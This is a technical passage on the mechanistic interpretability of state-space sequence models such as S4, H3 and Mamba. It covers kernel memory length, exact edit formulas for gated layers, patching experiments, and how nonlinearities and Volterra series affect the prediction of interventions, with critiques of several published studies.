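The memory length measures how far back a kernel extends. A long memory length alone doesn't show that distant inputs affect the network's answers, because the kernel may be in a channel whose output the later layers don't use.

One way to test whether a trained network relies on inputs from many steps back is to set K_k to zero for every lag from M onward and run the network without retraining it, for several values of M. If the layer runs as a recurrence, subtracting C A^M x_{t−M} from y_t has the same effect, because this term is the contribution of inputs at least M steps old. Its size on real data shows how much those inputs contribute, even if they are not independent.

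Truncation can reduce accuracy even when the distant inputs carry no useful information. In the kernel 0.9^k + 0.001 × 0.999^k, truncating after lag 22 removes 1 percent of the energy but 17 percent of the response to a constant input. Later layers then receive values outside their training range. Replacing the removed part with its average over the dataset, as in mean ablation, prevents this constant shift.

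Whether the task needs the reach depends on whether another network could learn it with a shorter kernel. This can be tested by training again from the start with a kernel of only M values. If accuracy holds up, this type of network can do the task without a longer kernel. If accuracy falls, the task may need a longer kernel, or the short one may be harder to train.

Short kernels also reach further when layers are stacked. With n layers and M values in each kernel, information can travel n(M − 1) steps. If the classifier averages the last layer's outputs over all positions, it can combine evidence from the entire sequence without a long kernel.

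### Kernels trained on images and text

When S4 first solved Path-X in 2021, its developers published plots of some trained kernels, with each kernel's 16,384 values folded into a 128-row image. The first-layer kernels covered only a few rows of nearby pixels, while the last-layer kernels covered all 16,384 pixels and combined whole columns of the image. These plots are evidence of how far the kernels reach in one trained model, but they don't show how accuracy would change if the last-layer kernels were shorter.

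Later work showed that a kernel's reach depends on the data. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) trained S4 to fill in masked parts of a task's own inputs before training it on the labels. This pretraining raised accuracy on Text, a task of classifying movie reviews read character by character, from 86.8 to 90.3 percent, and on Path-X from 96.4 to 96.9 percent. After pretraining, the kernels decayed at different rates across tasks and layers. On Text, they were more local than the HiPPO kernels that S4 starts from. On Path-X, they had peaks that lined up with the images' 128-pixel rows.

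At each lag, Amos and colleagues plotted the largest |K_k| across all channels and both directions. This maximum bounds every channel's response at that lag, but one slowly decaying channel can make a whole layer look long-range. The kernels also come from before training on the labels, when the network had been trained only to fill in missing characters or pixels. The later training may have changed them before the network reached the reported accuracy.

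The local kernels on Text agree with an earlier experiment on the same movie reviews. In *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) used a long convolution that is not a state-space layer and imposed decay by multiplying the kernel value at position p by 1/p^t. They tried values of t from 0 to 2 and found that decay was crucial for good accuracy. This shows that the weighting matters, but not how short the kernel could be, because a network can favour recent inputs and still use distant ones. For example, with t = 1 and values that are equal before the decay is applied, a kernel of 4,096 steps has 99 percent of its energy in the first 60 positions, but 99 percent of its absolute sum takes about 3,750.

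Solozabal and colleagues directly tested how much kernel memory a network needs on sequential CIFAR, where it classifies 32 × 32 photographs read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. S4D kernels trained at full length had peaks at multiples of 32, which correspond to nearby pixels in the rows above, and were almost zero beyond the first few peaks. They then retrained the network with progressively shorter kernels and report that it kept its original accuracy with only 32 values per kernel. Below that, accuracy fell gradually. They plot these results but don't give the accuracy at 32 values. In a separate comparison, full-length S4D-Lin averaged 90.4 percent over three seeds.

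A kernel of length 32 covers lags 0 to 31, one step short of the pixel directly above. The full-length kernels have a peak at lag 32, yet a network with length-32 kernels performs about as well. Removing that peak from the original network might still harm it, since its later layers were trained with the peak present. The four layers of the short-kernel network can together pass information over 4 × 31 = 124 steps, or nearly four rows.

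They also computed the H-infinity norm of every one-input, one-output system in the network, 128 in each of four layers. Of these 512 systems, only some in the first layer, with initial values of Δ in a narrow range, had a norm that was not negligible. This does not establish that the other systems are unused, because the mixing weights after a system can amplify a weak output. (If the plotted values are squared, as in the paper's definition, small gains will look even smaller than they are.)

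Solozabal and colleagues also kept the state-space layers only in the first part of the network, replaced the later ones with functions that return their input unchanged, and retrained. The first layer accounted for almost all of the benefit, which supports the finding about layers. Because they retrained the network, the result shows that it could have done nearly as well without the later state-space layers, but the original network may still rely on them.

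They conclude that even the hardest Long Range Arena tasks can be solved with a reach much shorter than the input. The retraining experiment is good evidence of this for sequential CIFAR, subject to the qualification about stacked layers. The evidence for Path-X is weaker. It consists of plots of average kernel magnitude, which have peaks at multiples of 128 and show only the first part of each kernel. Li and colleagues' plot of S4 kernels on Path-X also shows decay, but it stops at position 4,096, a quarter of the sequence. Neither set of plots can rule out last-layer kernels like those in the 2021 plots. Retraining on Path-X with short kernels would settle whether the task needs long ones.

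With the 1,024 pixels in a fixed random order, S4D-Lin reached only 64.5 percent, a drop of 26 points. The drop combines two difficulties. The random order moves related pixels far apart, which tests long-range memory, but it also makes the lag between neighbouring pixels vary across the image. A time-invariant kernel applies the same weight to a given lag everywhere, so it would struggle with such data even if its memory were perfect.

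In all of these image and text studies, the conclusions about reach come from lags. Solozabal and colleagues also use frequencies, but mainly to relate the spacing of the peaks to the width of the image. These findings would hold even if whether a kernel is low-pass were unrelated to whether it is long-range.

### Kernels trained on source code

Conclusions about code models depend much more on frequency. In *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained six one-layer networks to detect security vulnerabilities in ReVeal, a dataset of 22,734 functions from Chromium and the Linux Debian kernel. Four of the networks contained an S4D layer. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags).

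| Network | Dominant frequency of S4D kernel | Period (tokens) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | none | none | 87.66 |
| Depthwise separable convolution | none | none | 87.57 |
| S4D alone | 0.18 | 5 to 6 | 87.02 |
| Depthwise separable convolution with S4D | 0.086 | 12 | 87.17 |
| Convolution, then S4D | 0.14 | 7 | 86.22 |
| Convolution output multiplied by the token embeddings, then S4D | 0.02 | 50 | 88.03 |

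Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that S4D alone learned only short-range dependencies, while the network with the best score captured long-range ones. That network does have the lowest dominant frequency, but among the other three S4D networks, a lower dominant frequency doesn't consistently go with a better score. Placing a convolution before S4D lowered the dominant frequency from 0.18 to 0.14, but F1 fell by 0.8 points.

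The differences in F1 are also small, and the paper reports neither repeated seeds nor error bars. The test set is a tenth of the data, about 2,273 functions. The best network's accuracy was 88.26 percent and the plain convolution's was 87.64 percent, a difference of about 14 functions. Training with a different seed could easily change the order.

The scores are also hard to interpret because about 90.1 percent of the functions have no vulnerability. If the test set has the same proportions, a program that always answers "not vulnerable" would be more accurate than all six networks. In the published results, recall equals accuracy for every network, which happens when recall is averaged over both classes, weighted by their size. If F1 is averaged the same way, that program would score about 85.5, which the best network exceeds by 2.5 points and the worst by 0.7.

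Even a large and repeatable difference in F1 would not establish the conclusion about range. A dominant frequency of 0.02 means that the kernel most strongly amplifies oscillations with a period of 50 tokens, not that it remembers 50 tokens. Likewise, a kernel with a dominant frequency of 0.18 isn't limited to remembering five or six tokens, because a slowly decaying mode at that frequency could continue across all 256 tokens of the study's longest input. Computing the effective memory length of the four kernels would show their range and take only a few lines of code.

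Wu and colleagues, from the same research group, criticize relying on the dominant frequency because a sharp peak there can hide the fact that most of the gain is elsewhere. SSM-Interpret uses the centroid and the low-to-high ratio instead. They applied it to all 24 kernels of the 12-layer CodeSSM. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the kernels of CodeSSM and its variants for values that left few outliers, so the thresholds may not suit other families of models.

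They report that the centroid changed by less than 0.8 percent when the kernel length rose from 256 to 4,096, and they take this as a sign that the classification extends to longer inputs. But the centroid would also be stable if the kernels had decayed almost to zero by lag 256. In that case, even a kernel classified as low-pass would give almost no weight to most of a 4,096-token file.

Their main finding is that fine-tuning CodeSSM, which means training the general model further for one task, changed its kernels. When they fine-tuned it to infer the types of variables, the forward kernel in layer 1 became high-pass, so both kernels in that layer were high-pass, and the forward kernel in layer 4 became band-pass. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards short-range dependencies that made the model lose long-range information.

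To see what the model had lost, they tested how well its internal representations reflected the distance between two tokens in the program's syntax tree. Accuracy fell at the long distances of 5 and 6, as expected if the model had shifted towards short-range processing. But they report that the loss was especially large at short distances, where such a shift should have helped. They suggest that the model turned to short-range patterns without enough capacity to learn them. The kernels may instead have changed frequency without becoming shorter.

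A kernel's lag measures the number of tokens between two positions, which differs from tree distance, so tree distance doesn't settle this question. Wu and colleagues make a similar point with examples in which directly related uses of a variable are more than 1,000 tokens apart. CodeSSM also multiplies its forward and backward outputs, so neither kernel alone gives the response of the combined block.

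They then redesigned the model and trained each version with three seeds. The high-frequency version adds a convolution over three neighbouring tokens. Other versions keep the original design but use more kernels per direction in each layer. Two of the tasks are searches, scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR is the average of 1/position of the correct result, scaled here to run from 0 to 100.

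| Version | Code search (MRR) | Stack Overflow answers (MRR) | Type inference (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 kernel per direction | 25.31 | 76.02 | 59.24 |
| With three-token convolution | 30.26 | 78.33 | 60.04 |
| 8 kernels per direction | 31.30 | 79.80 | 61.22 |
| 1,024 kernels per direction | 28.19 | 76.01 | 60.38 |

The largest gain is 6.0 MRR on code search, far more than the standard deviations between seeds of 0.5 for the original and 0.25 for the version with 8 kernels. The improvement comes from a direct comparison of scores, but the explanation for it depends on using frequency as a proxy for range. The three-token convolution helped, as the frequency analysis had suggested, but increasing the number of kernels to 8 helped more on every task. A shortage of kernels could therefore explain the original model's weakness without reference to range.

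On type inference, the task that prompted the redesign, the convolution improved the score by only 0.8 points, and the gain depended on the group size, which controls how the convolution divides up the channels. The successful version used a group size of 8. With a group size of 4, F1 was 58.76, below the original model's score. In the early layers, the successful version's kernels were more often high-pass than the original's, although usually with a low-pass or band-pass kernel in the other direction. High-pass kernels in early layers are therefore compatible with better performance.

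Truncating the kernels would test the proposed explanation without using frequency. An analyst could shorten CodeSSM's 24 kernels to a series of lengths, both before and after fine-tuning on type inference, and measure accuracy at each length. If fine-tuning made the model depend on nearby tokens, the fine-tuned version should keep more of its accuracy when the kernels are short. Comparing the kernels' memory lengths before and after fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning had shortened them.

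## Gated layers such as H3: what stays exact

The kernel of a time-invariant state-space layer predicts the effect of any edit because the layer only scales and adds its inputs. H3 also multiplies together signals that both depend on the input. This multiplication is called a gate because one signal sets how much of the other gets through. Gates make the layer nonlinear, but its kernels stay fixed, and an analyst can still calculate the exact effect of an edit from the weights and one run without the edit.

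### How H3 computes its output

At each step, H3 multiplies its input u_t by three learned matrices to get a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The names come from attention. In the simplest case each of the three is a single number, and the layer then does four things:

k̄_t = Σ_i S_i k_{t−i}  (shift system)

p_t = k̄_t v_t  (first gate)

z_t = Σ_j R_j p_{t−j}  (diagonal system)

o_t = q_t z_t  (second gate)

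S and R are the kernels of two time-invariant state-space layers, here with any direct term D included at lag 0. Since k now stands for the key, the lags are i and j.

The shift system's matrix A moves every number in the state down one position and drops the last. If B puts each new key in the first position, a state of m numbers holds the last m keys. The entries of C are then the kernel values S_0 to S_{m−1}, and all later values are zero. Every eigenvalue of this A is zero, so the formula for decay time gives zero steps, even though the kernel can span m steps. The diagonal system is an S4D layer, whose kernel can extend over the whole sequence.

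Real H3 layers split their channels into heads. A head with two channels multiplies each of its two delayed keys by each of its two values, runs the diagonal system on all four products, and combines the results using the two queries. A final matrix mixes the heads. The formulas below apply to each product, and the effects add.

### The recall mechanism

Fu and colleagues designed H3 around tasks such as associative recall. The input is a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the correct answer is the value paired with that key. For the input a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a, the answer is 2. A single fixed kernel can't do this because it weights tokens by distance, not by whether their key matches.

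They also wrote by hand weights that solve the task for four keys and four values. Each key has its own head. In the head for a, q and k are 1 when the current token is a and 0 otherwise, while v carries a two-digit binary code for the current value. The shift kernel is (0, 1), which delays the key by one step, so the first gate opens only at the token right after an a and lets through the code for 2. The diagonal kernel is 1 at every lag, so it holds whatever has passed the first gate until the end of the sequence. When a appears again, q becomes 1 and the second gate releases the stored code. The heads for the other keys output zero.

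If a pair occurs three times, the stored code is three times as large, and a later nonlinear step has to decode it. A trained diagonal kernel can also decay, which weakens older pairs.

On this task, with 20-token sequences and a vocabulary of 10, a two-layer H3 network scored 99.8 percent, against 86.0 for S4D and 100 for attention. H3 also outperformed S4D on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters and measured perplexities of 21.0 for H3, 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a transformer, where lower values mean better prediction of the next token. These results show that the design works, but not that the trained layers learned the hand-written solution.

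### Editing one signal at a time

Putting the four steps together gives

o_t = q_t Σ_s R_{t−s} v_s Σ_r S_{s−r} k_r

Each term contains one query, one value and one key. With the other two signals held fixed, the output is therefore linear in the third, and the effects follow directly:

- Adding δ to v_s changes o_t by q_t R_{t−s} k̄_s δ, for t ≥ s.
- Adding ε to k_r changes o_t by q_t ε Σ_s R_{t−s} S_{s−r} v_s, with s running from r to t.
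- Adding η to q_t changes o_t by η z_t and leaves every other output alone.

All three are exact for changes of any size. Unlike in the ungated result, the coefficients include q, k̄, v or z, so they vary from one input sequence to another. One unaltered run supplies these values.

For edits to v, the matrix of effects is the diagonal system's Toeplitz matrix with row t multiplied by q_t and column s by k̄_s. Its diagonals are no longer constant, so measuring the effect of an edit at one position doesn't tell you the effects of edits at other positions. The kernel R still limits how far an effect can reach, because gating can't produce an effect at a lag where R is zero. But a large q_t can amplify a tail that looked negligible in a plot of the kernel.

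When an edit changes both k_r and v_s, with r ≤ s, the product at step s becomes

(k̄_s + S_{s−r} ε)(v_s + δ) = k̄_s v_s + k̄_s δ + S_{s−r} ε v_s + S_{s−r} ε δ

The last term, q_t R_{t−s} S_{s−r} εδ, appears only when both edits are made. It is added to the output in addition to their separate effects.

For example, let q be 1 at every step, with shift kernel (0, 1) and diagonal kernel 0.9^j. Let k_0 = 1 and v_1 = 2, and let all other keys and values be zero. The shift kernel delays the key by one step, so the product of key and value at step 1 is 2. Two steps later, at step 3, the output is 0.9^2 × 2 = 1.62.

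| Edit | Output at step 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 0 |
| Add 1 to k_0 | 3.24 | +1.62 |
| Add 1 to v_1 | 2.43 | +0.81 |
| Add 1 to both | 4.86 | +3.24 |
| Set k_0 to 0 | 0 | −1.62 |
| Set v_1 to 0 | 0 | −1.62 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | −1.62 |

The separate additions sum to 2.43, and the cross term supplies the remaining 0.81. The output requires both the key and the value, so removing either one eliminates all of it. The two ablation effects therefore add up to 200 percent of the output and can't be treated as each signal's share.

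A closed gate can also block a signal completely. If k_0 were 0, changing v_1 would have no effect, and an analyst who tested only that sequence could wrongly conclude that the layer ignores v_1.

### Editing a token

Changing a token changes q, k and v together. Suppose the edit adds a times some fixed vector to the layer's input at step r. (The edit comes after H3's initial normalization.) The query, key and value at step r then rise by aα, aβ and aγ, where the projection matrices determine α, β and γ. At any later step t the output changes by

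q_t [ aβ Σ_s R_{t−s} S_{s−r} v_s + aγ R_{t−r} k̄_r + a² βγ R_{t−r} S_0 ]

The first term is the token's effect as a key, the second is its effect as a value, and the third comes from multiplying the token's own key by its own value. At step r the query changes too, which can add a term in a³. The effect is therefore a polynomial in a, of degree at most three at the edited step and at most two at later steps. With the recall kernel (0, 1), S_0 is zero and each maximum drops by one.

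The coefficients depend on the surrounding tokens. Take the same two kernels, but let q, k and v all equal a scalar input u. For the input 1, 2, 0, 1, the output at step 3 is again 1.62, and adding 1 to u_1 raises it by 0.81. If u_2 is 3 instead of 0, the same edit raises the output by 3.51, because u_1 is also the key that multiplies u_2, which is no longer 0.

In this second sequence, 1, 2, 3, 1, adding a to the last token, u_3, changes the output at step 3 by 13.02a + 3a², which is quadratic in a. For a = 1 the true change is 16.02, but the first derivative gives 13.02. A second-derivative correction, like the one for attribution patching, removes all of the error at this step and every later one. When S_0 is not zero, the correction at the edited step also needs a third-derivative term.

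The polynomial can also be used to check whether an experiment has isolated the layer. The effect is zero at a = 0, so three altered runs with different values of a determine the remaining three coefficients, and a fourth run should fall exactly on the curve. If it doesn't, the measurement included something else, such as the normalization. A cruder test is to double the whole input sequence. If the projections have no constant terms, every output should become eight times as large.

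### Multiplying two kernels' outputs

CodeSSM, the code-search model, has a simpler gate that multiplies the output f_t of the forward kernel by the output b_t of the backward one. In the simplest case, where both kernels receive the same signal, adding δ at step s changes only f at later steps and only b at earlier ones. The product therefore changes by

K^f_{t−s} b_t δ for t > s, and K^b_{s−t} f_t δ for t < s

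Both are linear in δ. A δ² term can appear only at step s, where both factors change.

Multiplication also changes the frequencies in the signal. Multiplying oscillations with frequencies f_1 and f_2 gives oscillations at f_1 − f_2 and f_1 + f_2. If both frequencies lie in the high-pass range, between 1/3 and 1/2, their difference is below 1/6. Their sum is between 2/3 and 1, which in a step-by-step sequence is indistinguishable from a frequency below 1/3. So if two signals lie entirely in the high-pass range, their product contains only frequencies below that range. For instance, two signals that flip sign at every step multiply to a constant. Wu and colleagues correctly note that multiplying two signals over time convolves their spectra. But it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that the product strengthens high frequencies further when both kernels in a layer of this model are high-pass,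 as in layer 1 after fine-tuning on type inference.

The product of two purely high-frequency signals thus contains no high frequencies. Real kernels let some of every frequency through, so the outcome in CodeSSM is less clear, but the multiplication can't explain a growing bias towards high frequencies.

### Mamba: when the edit changes the matrices

In H3 the gates sit outside the two recurrences, so S and R stay the same for every input. In Mamba, an edit to u_s also changes the matrices at step s, so the earlier formula for matrices on a fixed schedule,

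C_t A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s δ

is generally wrong for an input edit, even after an unaltered run has supplied the matrices.

Holding the matrices fixed can give the wrong sign for an intervention's effect. In a one-number version of the layer, the new state is (1 − g) times the old state plus g times the input, where g = 1/(1 + e^{−u}) and u is the input. The zero-order hold gives this update when A_c = −1, B_c = 1 and Δ = ln(1 + e^u). If the old state is 10 and the input is 0, then g = 0.5 and the new state is 5. Raising the input to 2 raises g to 0.88, which erases most of the old state and leaves a new state of 2.95. Holding the matrices fixed predicts a rise of 1, but the state falls by 2.05. The full derivative predicts a fall of 4, which is in the right direction but too large. No polynomial describes this effect for all sizes of change, because g contains an exponential.

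The effects of direct edits to the hidden state are easier to predict. Mamba's matrices depend on the layer's input and not on its state, so if the inputs stay fixed, adding v to x_s changes the output at a later step t by exactly C_t A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} v. The formula is exact for any size of v, but it applies only to that input sequence.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, nevertheless use the fixed-matrix product for inputs. They apply their summed influence score for image patches to text tokens, computing it for every token in a single pass from the end of the sequence to the start. They present the product as the derivative of the output with respect to the input, but in Mamba it is only part of that derivative because it omits the input's effect on the matrices.

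The published algorithm has further problems:

- It takes absolute values before adding up the state numbers, so opposing contributions can't cancel. In the earlier two-number layer, an input's effect after two steps is 0.81 − 0.125 = 0.685, but this method gives 0.935.
- It uses B without multiplying by Δ. Two tokens with the same B but step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1 appear to write equally strongly to the state, although the second writes about 100 times as much. Δ is the quantity through which Mamba ignores some tokens and stores others, so this omission matters most.
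- It leaves out the final decay factor A_t. If every decay factor were 0.5, the score would double each effect on a later output.

Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to three Mamba models in six experiments, varying factors such as the prompt, the position of key information and the sampling temperature. The mean score was higher for the larger models, and 6 to 11 times higher in late layers than in early ones. They infer that the score grows with the logarithm of the parameter count, but three models can't establish that, particularly as two have the same 2.8 billion parameters but score 214 and 292 on reasoning prompts. In one experiment, they measured how typos and reordered words changed the score itself. None of the six experiments included the most important test of an influence score, which is whether changing a high-scoring token alters the model's output more than changing a low-scoring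 one.

### Intervention experiments on gated models

The most informative experiments are in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025). They trained small two-layer networks on a much harder version of associative recall, with 32 pairs per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192. They corrupted the queried key so that the network could no longer find the answer, then restored the original internal vector at one position, just before the second layer.

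The position that rescues the answer reveals what the first layer did. If restoring the value token works, the first layer had attached the key to its value, and the second layer then looked it up. Researchers call this two-stage process induction. If restoring the final query token works, the first layer had already found the answer by itself. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for networks with 256 channels. (Based is a hybrid of short convolutions and a simplified form of attention.)

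| Network | Unaltered | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based use two layers for the task, while Mamba and Hyena do all of it in the first layer. Results from one-layer networks confirm this, because Mamba reached 96.25 percent accuracy with one layer and 91.25 percent with two, while attention failed with one layer.

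H3 never scored above 1.8 percent at any size, despite its near-perfect score on the original task. This may be because the hand-written solution gives every key its own head, which a layer with 256 channels can't do for thousands of keys. Arora and colleagues did not test this explanation. Since H3 hardly ever produced the right answer, restoring its internal vectors could not show whether it had learned the mechanism its designers intended.

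The clearest parallel to that mechanism is in Mamba. Before each recurrence, Mamba applies a short convolution, which is linear and time-invariant and spans four steps by default. Networks trained without this convolution, or with a span of one, failed at associative recall, but a span of two was enough. Restoring the convolution's output at different positions showed that in nine of the ten successful networks it carried the key's information to the next key, two steps later. In the remaining network it carried the information to the value, as H3's shift kernel is meant to. A span of two can't carry information two steps within one layer, so the networks with that span must have worked differently.

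Arora and colleagues also created Associative Treecall, a task in which a grammar generates the sequence and the distance between a key and its value varies. A fixed offset such as H3's (0, 1) can't pair them reliably. Mamba learned the task even without its short convolution, scoring 93.4 percent. Restoring the value token recovered most of its performance, so it had switched to two-layer induction. In a version that tested pairs absent from training, H3 did better than Mamba at three of five model sizes, although it did poorly on familiar pairs. H3's failure on the large recall task therefore doesn't mean it can't learn associations.

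These restorations replace everything the second layer receives at one position. In a gated layer, this changes the query, key and value at once, so the result doesn't show which of them carried the information. Patching the key alone and then the value alone would separate their effects. In H3, the formulas above also predict both effects before the experiment, along with the cross term from patching the two together.

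Other experiments scale a signal instead of replacing it. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of Mamba's activations that limit its performance, then multiplied them by 2 or 5 while the model ran. They chose the factors on general text and applied the method to seven models, including Mamba-2 and Hyena. Scores on six benchmarks rose by 8.27 percent on average.

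The gain is evidence that rescaling helps, but only weak evidence that these parts form a bottleneck. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the method selected 668 of 768 candidates, and a random selection of the same size would include about 581 of the same ones. The researchers call the selected parts "Delta-sensitive", after Mamba's step size Δ, but they chose parts that varied strongly across inputs and whose removal reduced accuracy. Neither criterion shows that Δ causes the variation.

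Mohan and colleagues also ablated parts of the model linked to factual knowledge and report a 394.1 percent increase in perplexity. That figure matches only one of the nine types of fact they list, the network that first broadcast a programme. Across all nine, the increases range from 46 percent for continents to 475 percent for capitals and average about 198 percent.

The effect of scaling depends on both the factor and the signal being scaled. In an H3 layer whose projections have no constant terms, multiplying every value by 5 multiplies the output by 5. Multiplying both the keys and the values by 5 multiplies the output by 25, and multiplying the layer's input by 5 multiplies the output by 125.

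## Following an intervention through several layers with nonlinearities between them

In a stacked network, an activation function and often a normalization separate one state-space layer from the next. The first layer's kernel still gives the exact change in that layer's output, but the change that reaches the second layer also depends on the rest of the input sequence, so no single kernel can predict it. For later layers, an analyst can compute a first-order estimate of the effect, derive an upper bound on its size in some networks, and measure the true effect by rerunning the network.

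### From one layer's output to the next layer's input

Write a_t for the first layer's output before its activation function φ. If an edit changes a_t by d_t, the activation's output changes by

φ(a_t + d_t) − φ(a_t)

The kernel gives d_t, the change in the input to φ, but the original input a_t has to come from an unaltered run. If φ is a ReLU and a_t is −1, adding 0.5 brings the input to −0.5 and the output stays at zero. Adding 2 brings the input to 1, so the output rises by 1. If a_t were 1, the same two changes would raise the output by 0.5 and 2.

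GELU has no sharp threshold, but a first-order estimate of how it responds to a change can still have the wrong sign. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that GELU's slope peaks at about 1.129, where the input is √2, and is lowest at about −0.129, where the input is −√2. GELU therefore amplifies some small changes slightly and reverses the sign of others. At a_t = −1 the slope is −0.083, so a first-order estimate predicts that adding 1 lowers the output by 0.083, but the output rises from −0.159 to 0.

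Some models use a gated linear unit after the state-space layer. The unit computes two mixtures of the channels, p and g, and outputs p/(1 + e^{−g}). With p = 2 and g = 0, the output is 1. An edit that adds 1 to p and 2 to g raises the output by 1.64, while a linear estimate from the slopes at the original values gives 1.5. The slope with respect to g is proportional to p, so it has no upper limit unless p has one.

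Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the channels at each step and divides by their standard deviation, so a change in one channel alters the others. Four channels with values (1, 1, −1, −1) have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged. Adding 4 to the first channel gives (5, 1, −1, −1), which normalizes to (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82). The edit changes the first channel's normalized value by 0.63 and the second's by −1. Adding 4 to all four channels would not change the normalized values.

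The first-order effect of a change Δ_i in each channel follows from the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026). If n_i is the normalized value of channel i and σ is the standard deviation, channel i changes by approximately

(Δ_i − mean(Δ) − n_i mean(nΔ)) / σ

times its learned scale. In the example this predicts changes of 2, −2, 0 and 0, which have the right signs in the first two channels but are much too large.

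Normalization divides by σ, so it is most sensitive when the channels are nearly equal. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the values (100, 100, 100) are large but have no spread, so only the small constant ε added to the variance prevents division by zero. With the common setting ε = 10^-5, normalization can amplify a small edit by a factor of up to 316.

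In training mode, batch normalization averages over the examples in a batch. This couples them, as *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so an edit to one sequence can change the outputs for another. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages and scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, which adds no nonlinearity.

### Squaring between two layers

A network with two one-number layers and a squaring function between them shows what a nonlinearity does to lags. The first layer has the kernel 0.5^k and the second has 0.9^k. For a unit input at step 0 and zeros afterwards, the first layer outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25, … and squaring turns this into 1, 0.25, 0.0625, … The second layer's output at step 2 is

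0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.0975

Doubling the input multiplies every squared value by four, so the output becomes 4.39, a rise of 3.2925. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is 2 × 1.0975, so a first-order prediction gives a rise of only 2.195.

| Change to the input of 1 | First-order prediction at step 2 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.02195 | 0.02206 |
| +0.1 | 0.2195 | 0.2305 |
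| +1 | 2.195 | 3.2925 |
| −1 (removes the input) | −2.195 | −1.0975 |
| −2 (reverses its sign) | −4.39 | 0 |

If the original input had been zero, the derivative would have been zero too, and the prediction would have missed the effect entirely.

The squared signal decays as 0.25^k, but neither layer has an eigenvalue of 0.25. In general, squaring a sum of modes produces every product λ_i λ_j of their eigenvalues. As in CodeSSM's gate, frequencies add and subtract, so squaring a decaying oscillation produces one part with twice the frequency and one that doesn't oscillate. Fitting exponentials to a deep network's response can therefore give decay times and periods that don't belong to any layer.

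The decay rates that appear depend on the background. If earlier inputs hold the first layer's output at c, an edit that adds 0.5^k to it changes the square by 2c × 0.5^k + 0.25^k. This now includes the original rate of 0.5, which dominates at long lags.

Other activations can shorten or lengthen an effect. If a layer with kernel 0.5^k feeds a ReLU with a bias of −0.1, a unit input gives 0.9, 0.4, 0.15, 0.025 and then exactly zero. If the same layer feeds a tanh and the edit is 1,000 on a background of zeros, the output stays above 0.96 through lag 9, even though the mode's decay time is 1.44 steps, because the signal is still large enough to saturate the tanh. A memory length measured on a nonlinear network therefore holds only for the edit size and background used to measure it.

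### The Volterra series

The squaring example is a simple case of the Volterra series, which extends convolution to nonlinear systems in the way that a Taylor series extends a straight line. *Volterra Neural Networks (VNNs)* (2019) gives the version for discrete steps:

y_t = Σ_i W_i u_{t−i} + Σ_{i,j} W_{ij} u_{t−i} u_{t−j} + Σ_{i,j,l} W_{ijl} u_{t−i} u_{t−j} u_{t−l} + …

The first sum is an ordinary convolution. The second has a weight for every pair of lags, the third has one for every triple, and so on. *The Volterra signature* (2026) places S4's recurrence at the first level of this hierarchy. H3's output is a pure third-order term if its projections have no constant terms.

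In the squaring example, only the second-order weights are nonzero:

W_{ij} = Σ_m 0.9^m 0.5^{i−m} 0.5^{j−m}, with m running from 0 to the smaller of i and j

The weight W_{22} is 1.0975, the output calculated above. The weights for unequal lags describe interactions between inputs at different steps. A unit input at step 0 alone gives 1.0975 at step 2, and a unit input at step 1 alone gives 1.15. Both together give 3.3975, which exceeds the sum of the separate outputs by 1.15. This excess is W_{12} + W_{21}, or twice 0.575.

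*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) describes Volterra series as able to approximate any continuous map that commutes with shifts, to any accuracy, under suitable regularity conditions. In practice, the number of weights grows too quickly with the order to tabulate them. For 1,000 lags, there are 1,000 first-order weights, 500,500 distinct second-order weights and about 167 million distinct third-order weights. Stacking layers also raises the order. Two squaring functions in successive layers give a fourth-order system, while GELU produces terms of unlimited order even in one layer. A ReLU has no Taylor series around a zero input because it has a corner there.

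The series is useful mainly for explaining why additivity fails. Its weights depend only on lags, so the nonlinear stack is still time-invariant if it starts at rest. Delaying the whole sequence together with the edit therefore delays the effect by the same amount. Moving the edit within a fixed sequence can also change the effect itself, because the edit then interacts with different neighbours.

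### Predicting the effect in a deep model

For a trained network with many layers, a practical analysis has four steps:

1. Run the network once without the edit and record the value that enters every nonlinearity at every step. Compute the exact change d_t = K_{t−s} δ in the first layer's output, adding Dδ at step s.
2. Multiply d_t by the recorded slope of the activation at each step, apply the channel mixing, add the change carried by the residual connection, and multiply by the Jacobian of the normalization. Convolve the result with the next layer's kernels, and repeat up to the output.
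3. Run the network again with the edit and subtract the two outputs.
4. Report the difference between prediction and measurement, as a share of the largest measured effect, for several edit sizes, of both signs, and at each lag.

With one channel, two layers and only an activation between them, the prediction in step 2 is

Σ_r K^(2)_{t−r} φ'(a_r) K^(1)_{r−s} δ, with r running from s to t

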